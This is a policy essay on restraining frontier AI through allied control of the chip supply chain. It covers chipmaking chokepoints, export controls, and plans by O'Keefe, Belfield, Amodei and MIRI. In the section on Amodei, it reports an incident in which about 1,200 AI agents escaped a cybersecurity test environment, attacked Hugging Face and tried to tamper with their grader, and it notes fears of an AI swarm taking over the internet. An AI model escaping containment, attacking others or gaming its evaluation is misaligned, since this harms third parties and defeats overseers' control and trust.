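# Allied AI restraint first, backed by control of the chip supply chain

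## How AI chips are made and which states can withhold them

Under plans for allied AI restraint, the United States and the allied states that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines would limit their own AI developers without waiting for a worldwide treaty. Restraint means binding limits that a state puts on its own developers, such as a cap on computing power, a waiting period or a ban on certain systems. The states that go first form the founding coalition. A state that has not accepted the coalition's restraint is an outsider, and China is the most important outsider.

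Supporters of allied restraint argue that rivals may not be able to build autonomous AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, if they are denied compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. A handful of states control the supply of compute. This argument responds to the common objection that if one country holds back, another will build autonomous AI first. A related worry has long shaped American policy. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), opens its analysis with what Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said of China in December 2023, "No way are we going to let them catch up." The strength of the supporters' argument depends first on who makes each part of the chip supply chain.

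### Why frontier models need so many chips

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical parameters to improve its outputs. Each round of adjustment takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, which engineers count as floating-point operations, or FLOP. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* places GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in the 10²⁵ FLOP class, and an American rule of January 2025 set the frontier at 10²⁶ FLOP.

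Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip that analysts use as a standard unit for counting computing power, performs about 10¹⁵ such operations a second at its peak. If it sustains 40% of that peak, a single chip would need 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) seconds, or nearly 8,000 years, to reach the frontier threshold. Fifty thousand of them working together would need about two months. An ordinary computer processor would be far slower because it is designed for varied tasks done in sequence, whereas an AI chip performs thousands of the same simple operations at once.

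OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, according to CSIS. Fleets have grown a great deal since. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, draws on earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage, and put the world's cumulative stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. A separate Epoch AI estimate is that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025 and 16 million were in operation, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. These are best guesses, but even if they were off by a third in either direction, a frontier developer would still need more chips than it could easily hide or buy quietly.

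A shortage of chips may hold a follower back less than the raw totals suggest. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, by Bradford, Li and Waxman, reports that DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, claimed to have matched ChatGPT's results with only about 2,000 of Nvidia's lower-performance chips. If the company's figure is roughly right, the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability falls quickly once somebody has shown how to reach it.

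### From design to finished chip

**Design.** Nvidia and its American competitors design their chips and have other companies manufacture them. They use specialised design software and ready-made circuit blocks. According to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which uses industry data from around 2021, American firms supplied 96% of the software and 52% of the circuit blocks, while Arm, a British firm under Japanese ownership, supplied another 43% of the blocks. Despite these shares, Lin thinks design may be the hardest step to control over the long term. Software and blueprints are easier to move than machinery, and China already holds a meaningful share of the market for designing logic chips, the kind that do calculations.

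**Lithography.** A chip factory prints the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light, layer after layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). The step below is deep ultraviolet (DUV), and its best version, immersion DUV, puts water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. EUV prints the finest features in fewer steps. A factory that has only DUV can get part of the way by exposing the same layer several times, at a cost in time and in spoiled chips. SMIC, the largest foundry in mainland China, reportedly used DUV machines in this way to make chips of the 7-nanometre generation for Huawei's phones. (The nanometre labels name generations of manufacturing process, and smaller means newer.)

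ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that builds EUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts its share of the overall lithography market at about 83% and reports that it shipped 48 EUV and 131 immersion DUV systems in 2025. Immersion DUV still prints most of the layers on every advanced chip, so it matters even to factories that own EUV machines. The only other company that makes immersion DUV machines is Nikon of Japan, according to ETO's *ArF immersion scanners*, an entry in a public database of the chip supply chain. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus, and Lin quotes a price of $150 million. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists 5,100 suppliers, which gives some idea of what a country would have to reproduce to build its own EUV machines.

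**The other chipmaking tools.** Between exposures, the factory lays down thin films of material (deposition) and carves the pattern into them (etching). For several kinds of this equipment, one or two countries hold nearly the whole market. The table gives market shares from Lin, again from around 2021.

| Tool | Leading suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research (United States) | 91% |
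| Rapid thermal processing | Applied Materials and two smaller firms (United States) | 90% |
| Tube-based deposition | Kokusai, Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 84% |
| Light-sensitive coating for lithography | Screen, Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 96% |
| Dry etching of conductors | Applied Materials, Lam Research (United States) | 84% |
| Dry etching of insulators | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 60% |

TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML first, followed by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA, the same top five as the year before. Below the top five, Chinese toolmakers made notable gains in etching, deposition and polishing between 2019 and 2024, according to ETO's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*, but lithography remained a critical constraint for them.

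**Fabrication.** A foundry is a firm that makes chips to other companies' designs, and Taiwan's TSMC is by far the largest. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's Samsung 5.9% and SMIC 5.4%. Those shares cover all kinds of chips, including simple ones that regulate power, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chips. "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories," said Zavier Wong, an analyst at the broker eToro, in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre devices to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. This competition hardly matters for a coalition, since Intel is American and Samsung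 is South Korean.

An AI chip can calculate faster than ordinary memory can feed it data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips and placing the stack beside the processor. Three firms share the HBM market. Counterpoint Research (2026) gives South Korea's SK Hynix 50%, South Korea's Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% for the second quarter of 2026 (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). South Korea therefore supplies more than four fifths of a part that every leading AI chip needs. China's CXMT had 10% of the market for DRAM, the wider class of working memory that includes HBM, up from 4% a year earlier. That growth is fast, but it is in ordinary DRAM and is little guide to how soon CXMT could supply HBM in quantity.

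Packaging, the last step, mounts the processor and its memory stacks on a common base. TSMC leads here too, and Counterpoint Research lists tight supply of advanced packaging among the reasons for the company's large share of the foundry market. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) reports a second bottleneck in substrates, the layered boards on which these packages sit. Substrates are holding up production of large AI chips, although Taiwanese substrate prices remain well below their 2022 peak. Packaging also leaves a gap in allied control of the supply chain, because Singapore, which is not an American treaty ally, had 98% of the market for integrated assembly tools in Lin's data.

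No state controls the whole supply chain. The United States could not cut off an outsider for long by itself, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each control at least one step that it does not. Together, these states could cut off almost anyone.

### Withholding chips, tools or cloud access

A coalition can refuse to sell finished AI chips, to sell the machines that make them, or to rent out computing power in its own data centres. Each measure takes a different amount of time to have an effect.

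A ban on chip sales reduces the buyer's new capacity after roughly three months, the time that Epoch AI assumes passes between a chip's sale and its first use. The ban doesn't affect chips the buyer already has. In May 2024, a year and a half after the October 2022 ban, DeepSeek released a model that it had reportedly trained on A100s stockpiled before the ban. But a stockpile loses about half its value relative to new chips every 1.9 years, because hardware performance has doubled about that often, according to an Epoch AI estimate that CSIS uses. The ban remains effective until the buyer can make comparable chips at home in comparable numbers.

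Withholding chipmaking tools is meant to prevent that, but it takes years to have an effect because machines already installed keep working. China bought heavily while it could, accounting for 41% of ASML's system sales in 2024 and 33% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of these were older machines for trailing-edge factories. A ban on servicing and spare parts would take effect sooner, because the machines cannot run indefinitely without them. Where no substitute exists, the effect of withholding tools can last a long time. Three American start-ups are working on rival light sources for EUV, but Washington Examiner's *Semiconductor supplier ASML continues to dominate, but for how long?* still predicts that ASML will keep its position well into the next decade. A ban on simpler tools is partly self-defeating, because TechInsights found that Chinese toolmakers picked up the business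 as foreign suppliers pulled back from China under the American controls.

Cloud access is the quickest to withdraw, because the provider can close the customer's account, whereas a chip keeps running for years after it is sold. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the US government could restrict much of the rental market. But a cutoff works only until the customer finds another provider. Renting also offers a way around a ban on chip sales, because the chips never enter the restricted country. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was projected to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Analysts count rented access abroad, along with smuggling, as "leakage", meaning compute that reaches a restricted country despite the controls.

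### Export licences and the foreign direct product rule

Most of these controls work through export licences, government permits that a seller must obtain before shipping a controlled item to a given country or buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides on licences for chips and chipmaking tools. It can approve a licence, refuse it or attach conditions. For some destinations it applies a presumption of denial, which in practice is a ban.

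CSIS sorts the American controls by what triggers the need for a licence. The trigger may be the item itself, if it is on a control list, or the buyer, if it is on the Entity List, as Huawei is. It may also be the intended use, so an otherwise uncontrolled part needs a licence if it will be used to produce advanced chips. Services can require a licence too. Since October 2022, American citizens and firms have needed one to support advanced chip production in China, even where no American goods are involved.

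On their own, these controls would not cover a Dutch or Japanese machine that never entered the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods made abroad with American technology. Under the December 2024 version of the rule, Washington claims authority over foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip, and it counts a chip as American-origin if American machines helped make it. Nearly every chip factory in the world uses American deposition and etching tools, so, as CSIS observes, practically every chip on earth is of American origin under this definition. For example, ASML builds the NXT:1980Di, an immersion DUV machine, in the Netherlands. If it sells one to a Chinese factory, the chips in the machine's control electronics bring it under American law.

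Washington does not have to use its authority to demand a licence, and it can exempt countries that control the same exports themselves. The Netherlands has its own licence requirement, which IEA's *Export control measures on semiconductors advanced production equipments* (2024) describes as covering DUV systems. One reason to prefer exemptions is that broad use of the rule against allies' products would be "diplomatically and strategically risky", according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), since a coalition needs those allies' goodwill.

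### The controls from October 2022 to May 2025

On 7 October 2022 the United States barred sales of high-end AI chips to any entity in China and restricted the supply of tools, parts and expertise for making advanced chips there. CSIS calls this a reversal of nearly thirty years of trade policy. The rules defined the forbidden chips by performance, and Nvidia promptly designed slightly slower ones for the Chinese market. The Bureau of Industry and Security later conceded that these offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". One of them was the H800, which DeepSeek used to train R1, the model that unsettled American stock markets in January 2025.

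Allied controls on chipmaking tools followed in 2023. Under American pressure, the Netherlands had already stopped ASML from shipping EUV machines to China (Pan, *How US-Japan-Netherlands agreement on chip export restrictions may play out in China*). It then added a licence requirement for further equipment, and Japan did the same for 23 types of tool.

In October 2023 the United States widened its definitions to cover the slower chips, including the H800, and more tools. The new list included lithography machines capable of 45-nanometre work or finer, a threshold far behind the leading edge, and ASML's chief executive told investors that shipments of the NXT:1980Di to China could suffer, Pan reported.

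The 2 December 2024 update to American export controls added 140 companies to the Entity List, expanded the foreign direct product rule and restricted high-bandwidth memory for the first time. The controls then covered finished chips, chipmaking tools and the memory used with the chips. They did not yet do much to restrict exports to the rest of the world, through which chips could still reach China.

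The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted all countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy AI chips freely. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could buy none. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Yemen, were each capped at about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and for companies that met strict security conditions. CSIS calculated that this cap equalled only about 13,000 of Nvidia's then forthcoming GB300 chips. The rule also covered cloud access and model weights, the learned parameters of a trained model. Trusted American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

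The rule is an instructive but incomplete precedent for the plans under discussion. It created much of what a founding coalition would need for dealing with other states, including an inner circle, conditions for entry and a way to ration supply to everyone else. But companies from the inner circle could keep deploying as much compute as they liked at home, and middle-tier governments noticed the asymmetry. CSIS warned that states which Washington deliberately kept a generation behind would look for a "Third Way" of their own or rely on openly published models, many of them Chinese. The Carnegie Endowment defended the tiers and wanted a longer list of favoured countries. It argued that controls aimed at one smuggling hub after another would only move the trade elsewhere.

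The rule never took full effect. Most of it was due to start on 15 May 2025, and the Trump administration withdrew it that month, leaving the earlier controls on China in place.

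## The case for allied restraint first, with chips as the lever

Plans for allied restraint keep the AI Diffusion Rule's rationing of chips abroad and add limits on the coalition's own developers, which the rule lacked. The plans differ on what to limit and on whether China should ever get the chips, but they follow roughly the same order of events.

The founding coalition first passes laws that bind its own AI developers. It then bars sales of chips, chipmaking tools and large-scale cloud computing to states without such laws. An outside state can buy these once it adopts equivalent laws, and inspectors check that it complies. Suppose India wants 200,000 AI chips for a national data centre. It would get export licences in return for writing the coalition's limits into Indian law and opening the data centre to inspectors. If the inspectors later found a hidden training run, the coalition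 would stop granting licences, and India would keep its existing chips but they would gradually fall behind newer ones.

Starting at home has a practical advantage, since a domestic law needs no foreign government's consent. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* leans towards this order, although an earlier scenario from the same group had put international coordination before serious domestic regulation. The group also expects American limits to slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. That can only apply to the part of Chinese progress that comes from imitation. Restraint at home may also persuade other governments that the export controls are a safety measure. (Others would start with China inside the agreement.)

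### Chips for Peace

The United States led in nuclear technology in December 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations a plan to spread its peaceful uses and contain its dangers. His speech, "Atoms for Peace", helped lead to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. In *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) proposed a similar bargain for AI, with chips and data centres replacing highly enriched uranium. By his count, the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so together they could shut out a state that refused the terms.

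Members would begin by regulating AI at home. Every frontier system developed or deployed on a member's territory would have to meet common standards, which would cover only risks of global catastrophe. O'Keefe's examples are a model that helps someone engineer a pathogen and an AI agent that escapes its operators' control. Developers or regulators would test each model for dangerous capabilities before its release. If a model had any, common rules would determine whether and how the developer could release it. The agreement would leave all other models to each country's discretion. O'Keefe expects that technical safeguards and ordinary policing will often be enough. Governments would find the relevant developers by monitoring who uses the most cloud computing.

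This is a mild form of restraint. The standards bind developers but slow a company down only when its model fails a test, and O'Keefe proposes neither a cap on computing power nor a waiting period. If safety research needs another year or two to catch up, *Chips for Peace* as written would not provide that time.

The second commitment is to share the benefits. Countries that stand to gain most from AI would contribute to programmes for the rest, especially for members in the Global South. The help could be subsidised access to finished models, work on adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, investment in local skills and infrastructure, or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to lead in drafting the terms. Some of them feel that benefit-sharing programmes in earlier international regimes, such as the IAEA's, fell short of their promises, and China may offer technology with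 fewer conditions. The help has to be generous enough to outweigh the burden of regulation. It also has to be hard for a country to keep if it leaves the agreement, unlike a stock of chips or a copy of a model's weights.

Finally, members would work together to keep high-risk systems out of non-members' hands. Developers would have to protect their weights from theft. Members would continue export controls on chips and chipmaking tools, and could extend them to large amounts of cloud capacity and the weights of dangerous models. More speculatively, O'Keefe suggests building mechanisms into exported chips that block certain uses. He thinks the arrangement might at first resemble COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War. Without this commitment, a country could skip the safety rules, build the dangerous system and take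 business from the members that had held back.

O'Keefe proposes a central organisation that would publish standards, which each member would write into its own law. He prefers this to an international regulator with direct power over national AI industries because he doubts that states would accept one. His models are the IAEA's safety standards and the Financial Action Task Force, which issues recommendations against money laundering. Experts from the organisation would inspect members, and members would assess one another. The most influential members, above all the United States, would also use intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy to find lapses and press for corrections. A state that still did not comply would risk expulsion, and with it the loss of frontier hardware and software.

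Expulsion threatens some members much more than others. A country that only imports chips has much to lose and little ability to retaliate. The Netherlands could respond to expulsion by withholding EUV machines, and the coalition could not survive expelling the United States. O'Keefe partly anticipates this problem when he says allies may want procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of the more powerful members. But procedures would not give the other members a way to penalize the United States if it exempted its own companies.

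O'Keefe acknowledges several open problems. Chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium, so controls on them cost more. Nuclear inspection took decades to develop, and nobody yet knows whether governments can monitor AI computing at a cost they would accept, or whether on-chip mechanisms would withstand a well-funded attacker. Arms-control bodies have also had persistent funding problems. Finally, the proposal works best if private companies do most of the frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. It works less well if a government builds its own systems for national security or regulates its national champion leniently, because that government would be regulating itself.

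He leaves open whether only democracies could join. He notes that China has shown some willingness to prevent an AI catastrophe and is also trying to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, the threat of exclusion will no longer work against China, the most important outsider.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

An inspection agency can find that a state has broken the rules and still have no way to make it stop. Haydn Belfield (2024) proposes a solution in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (the NPT is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty). An International AI Agency would monitor how each country regulates frontier AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a state without a regulatory regime certified by the agency could not import advanced chips, so the agency would need no power of its own to punish states.

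Belfield would apply the same rule to companies inside each country. A developer that refused oversight would not be allowed to accumulate the chips for a frontier training run. The oversight would tighten in stages. Companies would notify the government before a large run, and later submit a risk assessment, much as a nuclear plant's operator has to argue that the plant is safe. Eventually, companies might need regulators' approval both to start a run and to release the finished model. These limits are stronger than O'Keefe's because they can take effect before a dangerous model exists. Someone could steal a model during training, or its developer could lose control of it, and a test before release would come too late.

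Belfield would decide which training runs need scrutiny by how much computing power they use, with a starting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. He admits that regulating particular capabilities would be more direct, but developers often discover those only after training. The threshold would also spare nearly everyone, because he expects only a handful of companies to cross it, once or twice a year each.

Inspection would rely on records of the chips as well as visits to data centres. The Secure Chips Agreement would start with a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique identity. Members would then track each chip's chain of custody and carry out random audits, and later add security features to the hardware. Only after that would they use the agreement to reinforce the agency's monitoring. This order makes sense because a government can hardly set conditions on new shipments if it doesn't know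 where earlier ones went. One proposal that Belfield cites would let an auditor send cryptographic challenges to chips at random. A chip that didn't respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was doing.

Belfield argues that AI suits this treatment better than nuclear technology did. The dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Frontier training is also growing too large to hide. He projects that by 2030 a training run could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. That would take about 16 million H100s a full year at 40% of their peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about the same number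 of H100s.

The comparison holds only while the best systems need the most chips. Belfield says his proposals would be "much less motivating" if developers made their algorithms much more efficient or learned to spread a training run across many sites. DeepSeek's claim to have matched ChatGPT with a small number of weaker chips is an early warning of such efficiency gains. The largest training run might stay easy to detect while a smaller but still dangerous one fell below the threshold.

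His plan also includes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier systems together at heavily secured sites. Agreements with adversaries would come last, after the project has absorbed the remaining developers. Access to chips is again the incentive to take part. An ally that could not afford its own frontier system would get a share in one.

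### Amodei's plan to slow down behind a lead

Belfield expected his institutions to take years or decades, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, now fears serious damage within months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI progress has accelerated sharply since the summer of 2026 because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. An incident at OpenAI that July also alarmed him. As Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts, about 1,200 AI agents escaped the closed environment of a cybersecurity test. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with the system grading them. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

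Amodei wanted to limit China's access to chips well before he called for a slowdown. In January 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026), he argued that restricting chip sales to China would give democracies a "buffer" in which to build more carefully. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a later essay in which he pictured allied democracies using supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies. The September essay adds the proposal to use the buffer for a slowdown.

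First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. The evaluators would examine training as well as finished models, report incidents, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not insist that these steps happen strictly in order.

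Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take more time to align them (make them act as their developers intend) and to put safeguards in place. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. Today's models do show them, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. That depends on how productive safety research would be, which nobody has tested.

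**Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down.** If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to train larger models before next summer, they could violate Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a narrow category outright, whatever the justification, according to Lawfare. Agreements to limit output can fall into that category, and a detailed pact on when to release products may look like an agreement to limit output. Existing exemptions, including one that Congress wrote for joint research, offer only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight.

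Amodei therefore wants government support, including an antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that rules written with the leading companies' help would crush newcomers. The same article quotes Amodei's view that the best method is to regulate every frontier company in the United States, since that also covers those unwilling to cooperate. A law that limits each company directly avoids most of the antitrust problem, because the companies make no agreement among themselves. Only such a law counts as restraint in the sense of a binding limit set by a state. A high threshold like Belfield's would spare small firms, though it could still protect the leaders' position by slowing companies that try to catch up.

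Amodei proposes four levels of agreement with China, each harder than the one before. They run from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, with a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement as the third, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column by Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express. The Indian Express also mentions required tests of powerful models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, which is presumably the second level. Amodei considers a full global pause unlikely because it would be hard to verify.

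The speed limit has a verification problem too. Amodei models it on SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. Sinha objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside a company could tell the difference, so a speed limit is more workable at home than abroad. To enforce one between the United States and China, each country would have to let the other's inspectors, or a third party both trusted, into its leading laboratories.

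**The export controls stay in place throughout.** Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes Amodei asking Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also wants to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and to stop the theft of models and unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He argues that widening the lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later.

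According to The Indian Express, Amodei also says that American companies should not slow down unilaterally while Chinese laboratories are free to advance. He does want democracies to coordinate a slowdown before any deal with China. These positions are consistent if the slowdown delays the democracies by less than their lead over China, so the plan depends heavily on how long that lead is.

By November Amodei had moved from principles towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still wants to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Amodei also backs three bills on chip controls (MATCH,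 AI Overwatch and Chip Security) and now says that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. That is a more relaxed answer to the worry about China than he gave in September.

The evaluators have begun work, but their independence is in doubt. Sinha points out that a bank examiner works for the supervisor, whereas these evaluators have contracts with the companies they examine. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Mowshowitz adds that the laboratories, to protect their intellectual property, have not given evaluators the full access they promised. Such an arrangement may improve safety inside a company, but it would do less to convince a foreign government that American developers had slowed down. O'Keefe's inspectors from an international body would be more useful for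 that.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that the argument about authoritarian states applies only to a unilateral US pause, and he wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. If rivals are the main obstacle, chip controls that held them back would make a longer and stricter slowdown possible. But those controls would not persuade Amodei to support a pause if he would reject even a universal one.

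### Three uses of chip control, and where they conflict

Control of chips serves three purposes in these plans. It can protect the coalition's lead by limiting followers' compute while the coalition slows down. It can give states a reason to join, because governments that accept the terms get access to scarce chips. It can also stop outsiders from building dangerous systems at all.

| Plan | Protecting the lead | Paying states to join | Stopping outsiders |
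|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Gives the allies their bargaining power | Central, along with money and access to models | Central |
| Belfield | Secondary; the allied project would pool the lead | Central; certified states can import chips | Central |
| Amodei | Central | No chips for China | Delays China; formal limits come by agreement |

A leaky ban may be enough to protect a lead, since the coalition only has to keep the follower slower than itself. To stop an outsider from building a dangerous system, the coalition has to keep the outsider's compute below what that system requires, and the requirement falls as methods improve. Suppose controls hold a country to a tenth of the compute it would need today, and better methods halve the requirement every year. The country would reach the threshold in a little over three years without acquiring another chip. Export controls that look successful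 at protecting a lead could therefore fail to prevent the dangerous system.

The purposes conflict when the coalition wants to win over China. Chips are valuable to China because they would help it catch up. A coalition that wants the largest possible lead cannot sell them, so it gives up the most obvious reward it could offer. Under Belfield's rule, a China with a certified regime could in principle import advanced chips, and the American lead would shrink as a direct result of China's cooperation. O'Keefe's open question about membership involves the same choice between keeping the lead and offering China chips. Amodei chooses to keep the lead, which leaves shared safety and American restraint in return as the only rewards for China.

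A control that stays in place whatever China does also gives it no reason to change course. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. That threat can work only if Washington is willing to relax or withhold the restriction once China agrees. Amodei hopes instead that a wider lead will make both sides readier to negotiate. If China were far behind, it might be eager for limits on the leader, but it might also suspect that the limits were meant to keep it behind. Beijing's first response was closer to suspicion. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a state-run newspaper that called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

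Sinha takes the criticism further with a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. It describes a race between two players, who weigh the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI and the chance that the prize does not exist. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. Sinha argues that escaping Subversion requires the laggard to fear a catastrophe more, and that cutting its chip supply is not enough. He therefore thinks that Amodei pays too much attention to chips and too little to sharing evidence of danger with Beijing. The model deserves some weight on relations between Washington and Beijing, but because it has only two players, it is little help with India or Brazil, which might find chips an attractive incentive.

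O'Keefe identified a different problem with rewarding smaller states with chips, which is that a country would keep them even if its government later broke the agreement. The coalition could instead offer cloud access, which it can withdraw at once, but many governments would value that less than their own hardware because it can be withdrawn. On-chip locks might let a country hold the chips while the coalition kept some control over their use, but O'Keefe says nobody yet knows how robust such locks are.

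### The argument as five premises

The plans differ, but they share an underlying argument that a founding coalition can limit its own developers without giving China the lead in frontier AI, and can then extend the limits to other states. This conclusion depends on five premises.

1. The leaks are small. Leakage of every kind must add up to well short of what an outsider needs. Belfield's plan is especially exposed here, because the loss of chip imports is the penalty behind his agency's certificate.

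2. Dependence lasts. China and other outsiders must go on needing allied chips and tools for as long as the coalition wants its leverage. Amodei speaks of widening the lead over three to five years. Belfield's institutions might take decades to build, so his plan needs the dependence to last much longer.

3. China does not overtake a slower coalition. Small leaks and lasting dependence both support this premise, but it could also hold without them. mtslive, in *America First*, suggests that the United States may be the only country able to produce a frontier model, and asks whether it could slow down alone. If so, the coalition would have less need of chips to protect its lead. Amodei relies on this premise more than O'Keefe does, because he wants to slow progress and not just test its results.

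4. The allies hold together. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan must keep refusing sales that would profit their own companies, and every member must enforce the limits on its developers. One defector at a step that it alone controls could reopen the supply.

5. Outsiders prefer joining. Access to chips, models and money must be worth more to a government than the freedom it gives up, and worth more than what China or a home-grown industry could offer. O'Keefe's and Belfield's plans cannot grow beyond the founding coalition without this. Amodei could protect a lead for some years even if nobody joined, but his agreements with China would still need a willing partner.

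## The case for an agreement with China first

Allies-first plans seek China's agreement late, although China is the outsider most likely to make them fail. No other outsider is as close to making its own advanced chips or to overtaking a coalition that slowed its AI development. Some researchers therefore propose that the United States and China start the agreement together and use chip controls only against states that stay outside it.

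If China joined, it would be easier to restrain the remaining states with chip controls. The states that might still refuse, such as Russia or Iran, have no chip industry comparable to China's, so they would probably depend on imports for much longer. They would also start further behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up, and the agreement's founders could use that time to bring other states in or hold them back.

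The six-month figure is also a problem for Amodei's plan. He hopes for an extra year or two of safety research, but if the figure is right, the democracies could take that long only if China agreed or chip controls first widened their lead.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Their November 2025 draft agreement would prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until humanity knows how to do it safely. They think that could take decades.

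The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The drafters want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, but they expect to add states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. The question of which states to add would come up early, because the founders could not cut off an outsider's chip supply without Dutch and Taiwanese help. Neither founder makes EUV machines, and TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan. Since Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, even the form of Taiwan's participation would be contentious.

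The main limit is on the size of training runs. The last column below shows how long 1,000 H100s would take at 40% of their peak speed.

| Computing power used in training | Rule | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Under 7 hours |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 7 hours to 29 days |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Over 29 days |

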